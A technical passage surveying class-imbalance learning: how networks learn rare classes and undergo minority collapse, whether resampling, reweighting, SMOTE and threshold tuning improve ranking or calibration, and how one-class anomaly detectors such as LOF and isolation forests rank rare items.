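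In a larger test, they cut one of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 photograph collection from 5,000 training images to 50. Depending on the network, reaching 90% accuracy on that class took 2.5 to 5.5 times as long as reaching 90% overall, and the delay was generally shorter for larger networks. Accuracy was measured on the training images, so a network can reach 90% on the rare class by memorising its 50 photographs.

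These works disagree about how fast the wait grows with the imbalance ratio. Francazi and colleagues expect proportional growth, Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect growth with the square root of the ratio, and the minimum times of Bachoc and colleagues grow only with its logarithm. The photograph test supports slow growth. In ResNet18, cutting the rare class from 500 images to 50 lengthened the total wait by about half, assuming overall accuracy reached 90% at a similar time in both runs. Proportional growth would have made the wait ten times as long.

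A network may never learn some rare patterns. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) studies idealised versions of several training algorithms and finds it hard to guarantee that a network eventually learns all the rare patterns, because the outcome also depends on the starting weights.

### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network classifies every training item correctly, its last layer tends towards a simple arrangement that Papyan, Han and Donoho named *neural collapse*. With K classes of equal size, the features of all training items in a class converge to the class average. These averages lie at equal distances from their common centre and spread around it as evenly as possible. The angle between any two, measured from the centre, has a cosine of −1/(K−1), so it is about 96 degrees for ten classes. The weight vector of each class in the output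 layer lines up with the class average, and the network in effect assigns an item to the class with the nearest average.

Imbalance distorts this arrangement. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied the distortion by replacing every layer except the last with free choices. In their model, each training item i of class k has a feature vector h that can be anything, and each class has a weight vector w. Training minimises the usual loss within two length budgets:

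$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\text{loss}(W h_{k,i},\,k) \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert w_k\rVert^2\le E_W,\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i\lVert h_{k,i}\rVert^2\le E_H$$

N is the number of training items and n_k the number in class k. The budgets represent *weight decay*, the usual penalty on large weights. Suppose several classes are common and several are rare. Keeping the rare classes' vectors apart uses up length and improves only a tiny share of the loss, so the best solution moves them closer together as the ratio R grows. Fang and colleagues prove that the gap between them shrinks to zero as R goes to infinity. When they solved the model numerically, the vectors merged at a finite ratio, which they call *minority collapse*. Beyond that threshold, the network gives all the rare classes the same probability for any input.

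Fang and colleagues tested the prediction by training two types of image network, VGG and ResNet, on two ten-class datasets, and the rare classes' weight vectors did become parallel and equal in length. However, this took extreme ratios of common to rare training images. ResNet18 with seven common classes needed a ratio of 5,000 to 1 on CIFAR-10, which leaves one training image per rare class. Weight decay ten times stronger than usual lowered the threshold for VGG to about 100 to 1.

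Another of their experiments is more troubling for ordinary use. They kept five or six training images in each rare class and increased the number in each common class from the same five or six to a thousand times as many. Test accuracy on the rare classes fell, even though they had as many training images as before.

### Where the threshold lies

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for a version with penalties in place of budgets. With k_A common classes of n_A items, k_B rare classes of n_B items, and λ the geometric mean of the penalties on weights and features, the rare classes merge when

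$$\lambda > \frac{\sqrt{n_B}}{N} \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{n_A}{n_B} > \frac{1}{k_A}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{n_B}}-k_B\right)$$

With five classes of each kind, 100 images per rare class and λ at 0.005, the threshold is only 3 to 1. It is this low because the penalties are much heavier than people normally use. ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 under those penalties merged its rare classes where the formula predicted. The formula also gives a second threshold, √n_A/N, beyond which all the classes collapse together. This prediction was less accurate, as the network collapsed under a somewhat weaker penalty. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives similar thresholds for features that cannot be negative, as in most image networks, and recommends a lighter penalty.

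Just past the first threshold in Hong and Ling's solution, rare items still get higher log odds for the merged rare group than common items do. Sorting by the total probability of the rare classes would therefore still put rare training items near the top, but the network's output would not identify which rare class each one belonged to. This is a serious problem when searching for several rare kinds of fault, but it does not arise when there is only one rare class.

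Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, dispute how general minority collapse is. They prove that if the penalty is small enough, the rare classes stay distinct at every finite ratio and the model classifies all its training items correctly. Even so, the rare classes' vectors draw together. For ten classes, half of them rare, and a vanishing penalty, their formula gives these angles:

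| Common items per rare item | Angle between two rare classes' weight vectors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96° |
| 10 | 88° |
| 100 | 70° |
| 1,000 | 48° |

The two results are compatible. Complete merging requires a penalty that is strong relative to the amount of data, and crowding happens without one. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) proves that averaging the loss within each class and then across classes restores the even arrangement at any imbalance ratio.

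The experiments by Fang, Hong and Thrampoulidis and their colleagues all trained image networks of modest size from scratch. A large pretrained model starts with features learned from other data, which may already separate the rare classes, so the thresholds may not apply to it.

### What longer training repairs

The early drop and the period near the constant are usually temporary, because a network with enough capacity usually fits its rare training items given enough steps. More training doesn't undo minority collapse, because the penalised loss is lowest when the vectors are merged. In Hong and Ling's model every local minimum is also a global one, so more training brings the weights closer to the merged solution. Undoing the collapse takes a weaker penalty or a different loss.

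Errors on new items can also remain after the training errors have gone. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images in each of five classes and 50 in each of the others. The network classified every rare training image correctly by pass 120, and they continued training to pass 350. It then misclassified 9.7% of new photographs from the common classes and 98.1% of those from the rare classes. On handwritten digits with the same class sizes, the error on the rare classes was 6.2%. With no errors left on the rare training images, the error on new ones depended on how hard the classes were to tell apart.

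## Do resampling, reweighting and moving the threshold solve the problem?

The usual response to a classifier that misses the rare class is *rebalancing*, which means changing the data, the loss or the threshold to give the rare class more influence. All these methods can affect the results only by changing the order of the scores, or by keeping the order and moving the cut between the two labels. Either change may help someone who needs a label for every item, but only a better order helps someone who inspects the top of a ranked list.

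### What each method changes

*Threshold moving* leaves the trained model unchanged. The user tries many thresholds on *validation data*, labelled items not used in training, and keeps the one that does best on the measure they care about. A user who knows how much worse one type of error is than the other can calculate the threshold instead.

*Logit adjustment* shifts the scores by a formula. In the version that Mor and Carmon (2025) analyse in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, training runs as usual. Afterwards the user subtracts from each class's score z_c a multiple τ of the logarithm of that class's share of the training data, π_c:

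$$z_c' = z_c - \tau \ln \pi_c$$

Subtracting τ times the logarithm of each class's share from its score raises the rare class's score the most, because the logarithm of a small share is a large negative number. With two classes, accurate probabilities and τ = 1, this is the same as moving the threshold for the rare label from one half to π, the rare class's share.

With more than two classes, the adjustment can also change how items rank. Suppose two rare classes each make up 1% of the data. One item has a probability of 0.30 for the first rare class, 0.60 for the second and 0.10 for the common class. Another has 0.20, 0 and 0.80. The first item ranks higher for the first rare class before the adjustment. Afterwards its probability for that class is 0.33 and the second item's is 0.96, so the second ranks higher.

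*Class weights* multiply the loss of every rare item by a factor w. *Oversampling*, in its simplest form, copies each rare item w times, which has the same effect on the loss. *Undersampling* randomly discards common items until one in w remains, which has the same effect on average. All three train the model as if the odds of being rare were w times higher at every point of feature space. A logistic regression with the right shape and plenty of data adds ln w to its intercept and keeps its slope, so the order of the items stays the same. If the shape is wrong, the weights influence where the model makes its errors, which changes the slope and the order of the items. Undersampling also loses information, though Wang showed that it loses little while common items still far outnumber rare ones.

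SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, adds invented rare items. Chawla and colleagues introduced it in 2002, and 34,416 works had cited it by November 2026, according to Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. It takes a rare item x_i, picks one of its five nearest rare neighbours x_j at random, and puts a new item at a random point on the line between them:

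$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

SMOTE can change how a classifier ranks items, for better or worse, because some of the synthetic items lie where the training data had no rare ones. Suppose the common class lies around 0, and the rare class has a large cluster around +3 and only three items around −3. Two of the five nearest rare neighbours of each of these three items are in its own cluster, and the other three are in the large one. About 60% of the synthetic items that SMOTE makes from these three items therefore lie on lines that run through the common class.

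*Class-dependent margins* require rare training items to lie farther from the boundary than common ones. Lyu and colleagues proved that, for a linear model with an intercept and two separable classes, these margins change only the decision threshold.

| Method | What it changes | Can it change the order of the items? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold moving | the cut | no |
| Logit adjustment after training | each class's score, by a constant | only with three or more classes |
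| Class weights, copies of rare items | the influence of each item on the fit | yes, if the model has the wrong shape or training stops early |
| Undersampling | which common items the model sees | yes, partly through added noise |
| SMOTE | the rare items the model sees | yes |
| Class-dependent margins | the distance required from the boundary | not in a two-class linear model with an intercept |

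### Balancing against a tuned threshold

Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested whether balancing has any benefit that a better threshold does not. They used 73 data sets, after dropping 48 on which the strongest classifier already had an AUROC above 0.99. Four of their seven classifiers were older or simpler methods: a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a small neural network), a support vector machine, a decision tree and AdaBoost. The other three, LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, build many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers balanced the data by copying rare items or by using SMOTE or one of three variants of it.

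They scored the labels by *F1*, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P+R). The table gives the mean over all data sets.

| Classifier | No balancing, threshold 0.5 | Best balancing method, threshold 0.5 | No balancing, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Support vector machine | 0.366 | 0.483 | not possible |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.477 | 0.471 |
| AdaBoost | 0.454 | 0.497 | 0.482 |
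| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.514 | 0.504 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

At a threshold of 0.5, balancing helped every classifier. But for the last five classifiers, tuning the threshold without balancing did about as well as the best of five balancing methods, shown in the middle column. When the threshold was tuned, balancing the data as well helped only the MLP and the support vector machine. The support vector machine had no threshold to tune because its implementation gave labels without scores.

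The AUROC results split the same way between weak and strong models. SMOTE raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.804 for the MLP and from 0.790 to 0.808 for the decision tree, but CatBoost's went from 0.889 to 0.887. Balancing can therefore improve how well a weak model ranks items, but the weak models trained with SMOTE still ranked them less well than CatBoost did on the original data.

Elor and Averbuch-Elor also argue that earlier studies found larger benefits because those studies mostly used weak classifiers and a fixed threshold, and some chose the balancing method's settings by looking at the test results. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor chose settings that way themselves, all the SMOTE variants beat the unbalanced baseline for every classifier. They suspect that much of this gain came from overfitting the settings.

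### Later replications and an apparent rebuttal

Intharah and colleagues ran a similar benchmark in 2026 with six classifiers on 106 data sets. For each of the 636 pairs of classifier and data set, they compared SMOTE with no resampling.

| Measure | What it judges | Share of pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | labels | 83.5% |
| F1 | labels | 61.8% |
| AUROC | order | 49.7% |
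| AUPRC | order, mainly near the top | 34.3% |

*G-mean* is the square root of recall multiplied by the share of common items that the classifier labels correctly. It is the most popular measure in papers that propose new variants of SMOTE, and it favours them. For the two normal curves centred on 0 and 2, the cut with the highest G-mean is at 1, which is also where a classifier trained on balanced data puts it. A method can therefore get the highest G-mean just by moving the cut. With a random forest and with gradient boosting, tuning the threshold for G-mean gave a score about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did. None of the ten other oversampling methods in the benchmark had a better AUROC or AUPRC than SMOTE with either of these models.

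Of 69 papers that proposed a new method, 68 concluded that their own was the best. The exception, by Yadav and Vijay, was also the only study that had registered its protocol in advance.

There is contrary evidence. Kovács compared 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets in 2019 and found that SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. These are again weak classifiers, so the result fits with that of Elor and Averbuch-Elor. A more direct challenge comes from Musayev (2026), who reports in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* that SMOTE raised F1 by 0.076 on average across 45 tasks and four models. But Musayev compared SMOTE plus a tuned threshold with an untreated model at 0.5. The same experiment also measured a tuned threshold alone, so it is possible to separate the two effects:

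| Model | Gain in F1 from a tuned threshold | Gain from SMOTE and a tuned threshold | What SMOTE adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.035 | 0.170 | +0.135 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 | −0.021 |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 | −0.039 |

SMOTE helped only the MLP, so the study's results mostly match the earlier finding, even though the study looks like a rebuttal. Thirty of the 45 tasks were artificial and the other 15 came from three sources, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to other data.

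Musayev found that threshold tuning helped most at imbalances between 15 to 1 and 40 to 1, where the gain was 0.120. Beyond 100 to 1 the gain fell to 0.045, probably because the validation data contained too few rare items to locate the best threshold.

Errors in applying SMOTE can also make it look better than it is. If a researcher runs it before setting aside test items, it will create some of the training items by interpolating between test items and their neighbours. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications make this mistake. They cite a review of studies on predicting premature birth, in which more than 20 near-perfect results became much worse when the reviewers split the data before oversampling.

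### Why class weights fade in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* whether class weights work in large neural networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the share of test photographs that the network labelled "dog" followed the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relation remained. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions agreed on the label of a test photograph, compared with 78% of networks with the same weights but different random starts. The first figure is slightly inflated because each version's label was a majority vote of nine runs, but the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random start.

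The language model BERT behaved the same way when trained to recognise paraphrases, but the effect of the weights took more than 100 passes over the data to settle. People usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes, so a practitioner who stops there will still see the weights have an effect.

The explanation is that once a model classifies every training item correctly, training keeps lengthening its weight vector. For a linear model, let m be an item's distance from the boundary and ℓ the length of the weight vector. An item on the correct side with class weight w adds about

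$$w\,e^{-\ell m} = e^{-\ell\,\left(m - \frac{\ln w}{\ell}\right)}$$

to the loss. A class weight of w therefore acts as if the item were closer to the boundary by (ln w)/ℓ. For w = 256, ln w is 5.5, so the shift is 0.55 when ℓ is 10 and 0.0055 when ℓ is 1,000. As training lengthens the vector, the shift disappears, and the boundary approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which depends only on where the items are. Copying rare items has no lasting effect for the same reason. Mor and Carmon add that SMOTE doesn't help here either, since a point between two rare items can't be closer to a flat boundary than the nearer of the two.

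Anything that stops the vector from growing preserves some of the effect of class weights. Byrd and Lipton found this with weight decay, and early stopping works the same way. *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the vector's length and did not preserve the effect. Networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers, did keep some of it, though Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. They point out that the influence of a class weight depends on a penalty that users set for other purposes.

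They also made one class rarer by removing some of its photographs. Weighting the loss to compensate did not balance the network's predictions, but removing photographs clearly changed them. They suggest undersampling instead when the data set is large enough.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, for linear models with separable classes, weights change the speed of training but not the final direction. The remaining difference shrinks very slowly, as one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Training is faster when items near the boundary have large weights. Where the classes overlap, class weights permanently change the solution, much like a shift of the intercept.

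Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, with weights up to 128:1. The effect of the weights had vanished after about 230 passes through the training data. Weight decay restored some of it when the classes were equal in size, as before. But when one class was up to 16 times rarer than the other, the weights made no difference even with weight decay. Vo calls for more experiments, and three runs per setting are too few to settle the question. If the result holds, weight decay does not restore the effect of class weights on imbalanced data, where people most want to use them.

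### Mixing and tuning

A mixture of undersampling and oversampling might do better than either alone. *Restoring balance* calculates how these methods perform for a linear support vector machine in many dimensions, with two classes of equal spread. Given 100 rare and 1,100 common items, pure undersampling trains on 100 of each, and pure oversampling counts every rare item eleven times. A half-and-half mixture counts every rare item six times and keeps 600 common ones. In the calculations, pure undersampling was the worst of these methods. A mixture was best when the imbalance was severe, and pure oversampling was best when it was mild. Experiments on images of handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

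The calculations rank the options by balanced accuracy, which depends on the classification threshold. The same paper finds that AUROC is rather insensitive to imbalance because it ignores the intercept, the quantity that imbalance changes most. The advantage of mixing is therefore good evidence for using it to assign labels, but much weaker evidence for using it to rank cases.

Mor and Carmon compare margins with logit adjustment in a model with very many features, where each class follows a spherical normal distribution. They find that ordinary training fails because noise from the common classes swamps a rare class's weight vector. Without intercepts, each class's weight vector is roughly the sum of its own training items minus the average of all the class sums, and the sum of 5,000 items contains about ten times as much random noise as the sum of 50. Requiring a margin proportional to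 1/N for a class with N items turns the sums into averages, which removes the problem.

The size of the effect can be calculated from their formulas. Take two classes of equal signal strength (set to 1), with 10 rare and 1,000 common training items and no intercept. Ordinary training misses 38% of new rare items. Undersampling to 10 items of each class lowers the error rate to 1.3%, and well-tuned margins lower it to 0.08%. But if the model has an intercept, moving the threshold after ordinary training also lowers it to 0.08%, because with two classes such a model already learns the right direction and only its threshold is wrong.

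With more classes, margins can change the direction, and neither method always wins. Logit adjustment does better when all the classes are equally easy to recognise, and generally also when the common classes are easier. Margins with a learned intercept usually do better when the rare classes are easier. Mor and Carmon also derive the best settings. For logit adjustment with a learned intercept, in the limit of many features, the best shift is proportional to the number of items in a class, whereas the usual recipe uses the logarithm of that number. These settings worked well for a simple classifier trained on fixed image features from CLIP, a large pretrained network. When they trained the whole of CLIP further, their shift was slightly better than the usual one with ten classes and worse in the two tests with fewer classes. The theory assumes fixed features, so it is a reasonable starting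 point for tuning but doesn't replace it.

### Inflated probabilities

Rebalancing damages *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 2% of patients with a predicted risk of 2% have the disease. Calibration matters most in medicine, where doctors use predicted risks to decide on treatment and to inform patients.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, using simulations and a case study on diagnosing ovarian cancer. All three methods produced models that strongly overestimated the probability of the rare outcome, and none improved the AUROC. They did improve the balance between recall and false alarms, but shifting the threshold of an uncorrected model did this about equally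 well.

Larger studies on real patients, which Intharah and colleagues review, found similar results. One developed 1,566 prediction models on four health databases and found that random oversampling and undersampling caused the models to overestimate risks and generally did not improve the AUROC. In another, which covered ten clinical data sets with more than 600,000 patients, resampling consistently worsened calibration and did not systematically improve ranking. In the benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 pairs. None of the 71 empirical studies in their survey reported a measure of calibration, so papers that propose such methods do not reveal the problem.

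For weights and random resampling, the inflation follows a simple rule. If training multiplies the odds of the rare class by w, a model that fits the rebalanced data well gives an item with true probability p the score q, where

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p = \frac{q}{q + w\,(1-q)}$$

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and a researcher balances the training data, so that w is 99. A patient with a true risk of 2% has odds of 0.0204. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of 2.02, or a predicted risk of 67%. An average patient, with a risk of 1%, gets a prediction of 50%. The second formula converts the 67% back to the true risk: 0.67 / (0.67 + 99 × 0.33) is 0.02.

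The correction repairs the probabilities without changing the ranking of the patients, but it works only if training has multiplied the model's odds by w. In a deep network the effect of the class weights can fade, and dividing the odds by 99 would then make the predictions far too low. The correction is also inexact for SMOTE, because the synthetic items change the distribution of the rare class as well as its size. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-examines corrections for imbalance in published clinical models, cites earlier simulations in which even standard recalibration could not fully repair the damage those corrections caused.

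### What rebalancing can do for a ranked list

Moving the threshold doesn't help when a search inspects only the top of a ranked list, and neither does logit adjustment if there are two classes. Reweighting and resampling might help, but mostly with models that ranked the items poorly to begin with.

In Musayev's results on a well-known set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, SMOTE helped one model and hurt another. Without SMOTE, a gradient boosting model had an AUPRC of 0.534 and could not reach 90% precision at any threshold. With SMOTE, its AUPRC rose to 0.792, and it could find 63% of the frauds at that precision. For a random forest, SMOTE lowered the AUPRC from 0.847 to 0.837 and the share of frauds it could find at 90% precision from 82% to 78%. But it raised the AUROC from 0.973 to 0.979, so an investigator who went by AUROC would have chosen SMOTE for the random forest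 and received a worse list of suspected frauds.

Rebalancing is therefore best treated as one setting among several, and compared with the unaltered data on precision among the top-ranked cases that someone will inspect. Changing the model may well matter more. On the card payment data, SMOTE greatly improved the gradient boosting model, but the random forest without rebalancing still produced the best ranked list.

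## Can a detector that models only the common class find rare items?

Rebalancing needs labelled rare items, but often there are none, or too few to show every form the rare class takes. An anomaly detector avoids this problem by modelling only the common class and ranking items by how poorly they fit the model.

A detector that models only the common class relies on what Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption, which is that most of the common class fits into a small, bounded part of feature space, while anomalies may turn up anywhere. The common class as a whole can still be unbounded. For example, a normal curve stretches to infinity, but 95% of it lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% should ideally draw the smallest region that holds 95% of the common class and flag everything outside it.

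### Four scores

The simplest score is the distance r_k(x) from an item x to its kth nearest neighbour in the training data. With n training items and d features, the density around x is roughly proportional to k/(n·r_k(x)^d), so sorting items from longest distance to shortest approximately sorts them from lowest density to highest.

A single distance scale fails when the common class has both tight and loose clusters. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, give an example with 400 items in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray item just outside the tight one. If the stray is closer to the tight cluster than the loose cluster's items are to each other, any distance threshold that flags it also flags much of the loose cluster. Their *local outlier factor* compares an item's density with that of its neighbours:

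$$\text{LOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,N_k(x)}\frac{\ell(o)}{\ell(x)}, \qquad \ell(x)=\frac{1}{\text{average of }\max\{r_k(o),\,d(x,o)\}\text{ over }o\in N_k(x)}$$

N_k(x) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of x, and d(x,o) is the distance from x to o. The local outlier factor uses the larger of d(x,o) and the distance from o to its kth nearest neighbour, which smooths out chance differences between very close items. The factor is close to 1 for items deep inside a cluster, whether the cluster is tight or loose. An item 1 away from a tight cluster whose items lie about 0.1 apart has a factor of roughly 10.

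An *isolation forest* does not measure distances. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, split the data at random, choosing a random feature and a random cut-off each time, until each item is alone. Items far from the rest need fewer splits. The score is

$$2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$$

where h̄(x) is the average number of splits over many random trees and c(n) is the number expected for a tree built on n items. In an example by Liu and colleagues, four splits isolated an outlier and twelve isolated a point inside the cluster. For trees built on 256 items, c is 10.2, and those counts give scores of 0.76 and 0.44. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proves that the method is effective at detecting geometrically isolated points in a finite sample.

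An *autoencoder* has one network, f, that compresses an item's features into a few numbers and another, g, that tries to rebuild the item from them. Its *reconstruction error*, ‖g(f(x)) − x‖², serves as the item's score. Because the autoencoder has limited capacity and trains on common items, it learns mostly their frequent patterns and usually rebuilds unusual items poorly. But it can rebuild some unusual items well. If the common items lie along a straight line, for example, a linear autoencoder can learn that line and will rebuild a point far out along it with no error.

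Another weakness of detectors trained on unlabelled data is that rare items in the data can make one another look normal. If one program produced 30 nearly identical fraudulent payments and a nearest-neighbour detector uses k = 10, each of those payments has ten very close neighbours and looks ordinary.

### When low density is the right score

The best possible ranking sorts items by the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x), where f₁ is the density of the rare class and f₀ is the density of the common class. A detector that models only the common class can sort only by 1/f₀(x), even if it has learned f₀ perfectly. The two rankings are the same if rare items are spread evenly over feature space, because f₁ is then constant. No other distribution of rare items guarantees the same ranking for every common class, but the rankings can still match in particular cases, such as when both classes are normal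 with the same centre and the rare one is wider.

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) shows that a detector that models only the common class still makes assumptions about the rare one. The detector flags an item if its density relative to a *reference distribution* µ is at most a threshold ρ. The paper proves that this is the same as the least-error rule for separating the data from a second class that is distributed like µ and makes up a share ρ/(1+ρ) of all items. For example, a threshold of 1/99 corresponds to a base rate of 1%. Choosing µ and ρ therefore amounts to assuming where the rare items lie and how common they are. Nearest-neighbour density estimates and several other popular methods implicitly take µ to be uniform.

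The result also justifies the old trick of drawing artificial items from µ, labeling them rare and training an ordinary classifier. Researchers can even use it to compare detectors on test data with no known rare items. But such a test measures how well a detector finds items distributed like µ, and the real rare class may be quite different.

Suppose the common class has one feature, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For three rare classes, the table compares the ranking from a detector that uses this exact distribution with the best possible ranking.

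| Rare class | AUROC of the detector | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from −10 to 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Normal around 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Normal around 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the detector does just as well without rare labels. At a base rate of 1%, the cutoff that gives the fewest errors is 3.65 in either direction. In a million items, the detector finds about 6,350 of the 10,000 rare ones and raises about 260 false alarms.

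In the last row, the rare class sits where common items are densest. This could happen if a fraudster kept every payment close to the customer's usual amount. The detector ranks the rare items last, so someone working down its list would open roughly 690,000 common items before reaching the first rare one. The likelihood ratio gives exactly the reverse order. Of the roughly 86,000 items within 0.1 of zero, about 6,800 are rare, or one in thirteen. More data on the common class would not help, because the detector already has that class's exact density.

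### Closed and open regions

The detector has an advantage when new kinds of rare item appear. Suppose the common class follows the same normal curve, the known rare items lie around 4, and a new type appears around −4. A logistic regression trained on the known type gives higher scores to higher values of x. Its AUROC is 0.998 for the known type and 0.002 for the new one, which it ranks below nearly all the common items. The detector scores items by their distance from zero and has an AUROC of 0.995 for both types.

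A linear classifier divides feature space into two unbounded halves, so the region it assigns to the common class includes distant places with no training items of either class. A region is *closed* if a boundary surrounds it on all sides, and a closed region around the common class excludes everything far away.

Lau, Seck and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection*, measure how easily different classifiers form such regions. Their *closing number* is the smallest number of classifiers whose regions can overlap to form a closed one. In a space of n features it is:

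- 1 for classifiers that draw a ball around a point;
- n for *equality separators*, which label items common if they lie close to a flat surface and rare if they lie far from it on either side;
- n + 1 for ordinary linear classifiers.

In two dimensions, the closed shapes are a circle, a parallelogram and a triangle. With n features, almost any n equality separators enclose a region, but n + 1 linear classifiers do so only if they face the right way. If they face random directions, the chance is 1 in 2ⁿ, or one in four with two features and about one in a billion with 30. Neural networks built from linear classifiers therefore have no particular tendency to enclose the common class.

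Lau and colleagues tested this on records of network attacks. The training data contained normal traffic and one type of attack, denial of service, while the test data also had three other types. The table gives the AUPRC for each type. The one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of its training items without using attack labels.

| Method | Denial of service (seen) | Probing | Privilege escalation | Remote access |
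|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.435 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.220 |
| Support vector machine with attack labels | 0.959 | 0.787 | 0.037 | 0.524 |
| Network of equality separators with attack labels | 0.974 | 0.717 | 0.045 | 0.510 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.779 | 0.827 | 0.405 | 0.760 |
| Isolation forest | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.089 | 0.392 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.495 | 0.567 | 0.039 | 0.455 |

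The one-class machine did much worse than the supervised one on the known attack but better on all three new ones, by a wide margin on two. The other detectors had no consistent advantage on new attacks, so leaving out the labels does not by itself make a method good at finding unseen types. Equality separators also had no consistent advantage on new attacks and did about as well as the ordinary supervised machine. They did better than standard networks on most of the other data Lau and colleagues tried, including thyroid patients and photographs of defective products.

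Covering every direction also makes a detector less accurate, and the loss grows with the number of features. Suppose the common class follows a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, and the rare class follows the same distribution shifted by 4 standard deviations. A classifier that has learned the direction of the shift has an AUROC of 0.998 with any number of features. A detector that scores items by their distance from the centre of the common class adds up the noise in all the features, so its AUROC falls to about 0.77 with 100 features and 0.60 with 1,000.

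### Outliers nobody is looking for

The common class has outliers of its own. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) uses horses to illustrate the difference between an outlier and an anomaly. A Falabella, a very small breed, is an outlier among horses, while a zebra is an anomaly because it is not a horse. Both have a low density among horses, so a density score cannot tell them apart.

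Even a detector that catches all 100 rare items in a set of a million and flags only 0.1% of the common ones has a precision of 9%. The other 91% of the flagged items are common ones that really are improbable, such as a piano bought by a customer on holiday abroad, so a better model of the common class would still flag them.

Pelleg and Moore (2004), in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, separate useful anomalies from statistical outliers and let the user decide which are useful. They also assume that useless anomalies, like useful ones, can form tiny classes. In card transactions, for example, a small, tight group far from everything else could be a new kind of fraud or a fault in one shop's card reader. Since no one can tell from the features alone which groups matter, their method has an expert label a small number of items.

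Useless outliers are a serious problem when the search has one target, because each new source of harmless oddities pushes the target further down the list. They matter less when the user wants to inspect every oddity, for example to find faults in the data.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A density is a number of items per unit of feature space, so it changes when the units stretch unevenly. If z = t(x) is an invertible change of coordinates for a single feature, then

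$$f_Z(z) = \frac{f_X(x)}{|t'(x)|}$$

Multiplying a feature by a constant divides every density by the same number, so the order stays the same, but taking a logarithm can change the order. About 90% of payments spread evenly between €1 and €10,000 are above €1,000, compared with 25% if they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Whether the even-spread condition holds therefore also depends on the choice of scale.

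*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) uses the classes in the second row of the earlier table, normal curves centred on 0 and 1. In the original coordinate x, the detector's AUROC is 0.64. Replacing x with z, the share of common items below x, makes the common class uniform, so every item has the same density and the AUROC is 0.50. With z = tanh(x + 2), the common items are densest where the rare ones lie, and the AUROC is about 0.25. The best possible AUROC is 0.76 in all three cases, because changing the coordinate to z = t(x) divides both f₁ and f₀ by |t′(x)|, which cancels in the likelihood ratio.

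Kasieczka and colleagues trained detectors on a two-feature version of this example and saw the same failures. In a more realistic test, they used simulated particle collisions described by the masses of two jets (sprays of particles). They selected the 1% most anomalous collisions twice, once using the masses and once using their logarithms, and the two selections agreed on only about 20% of the collisions.

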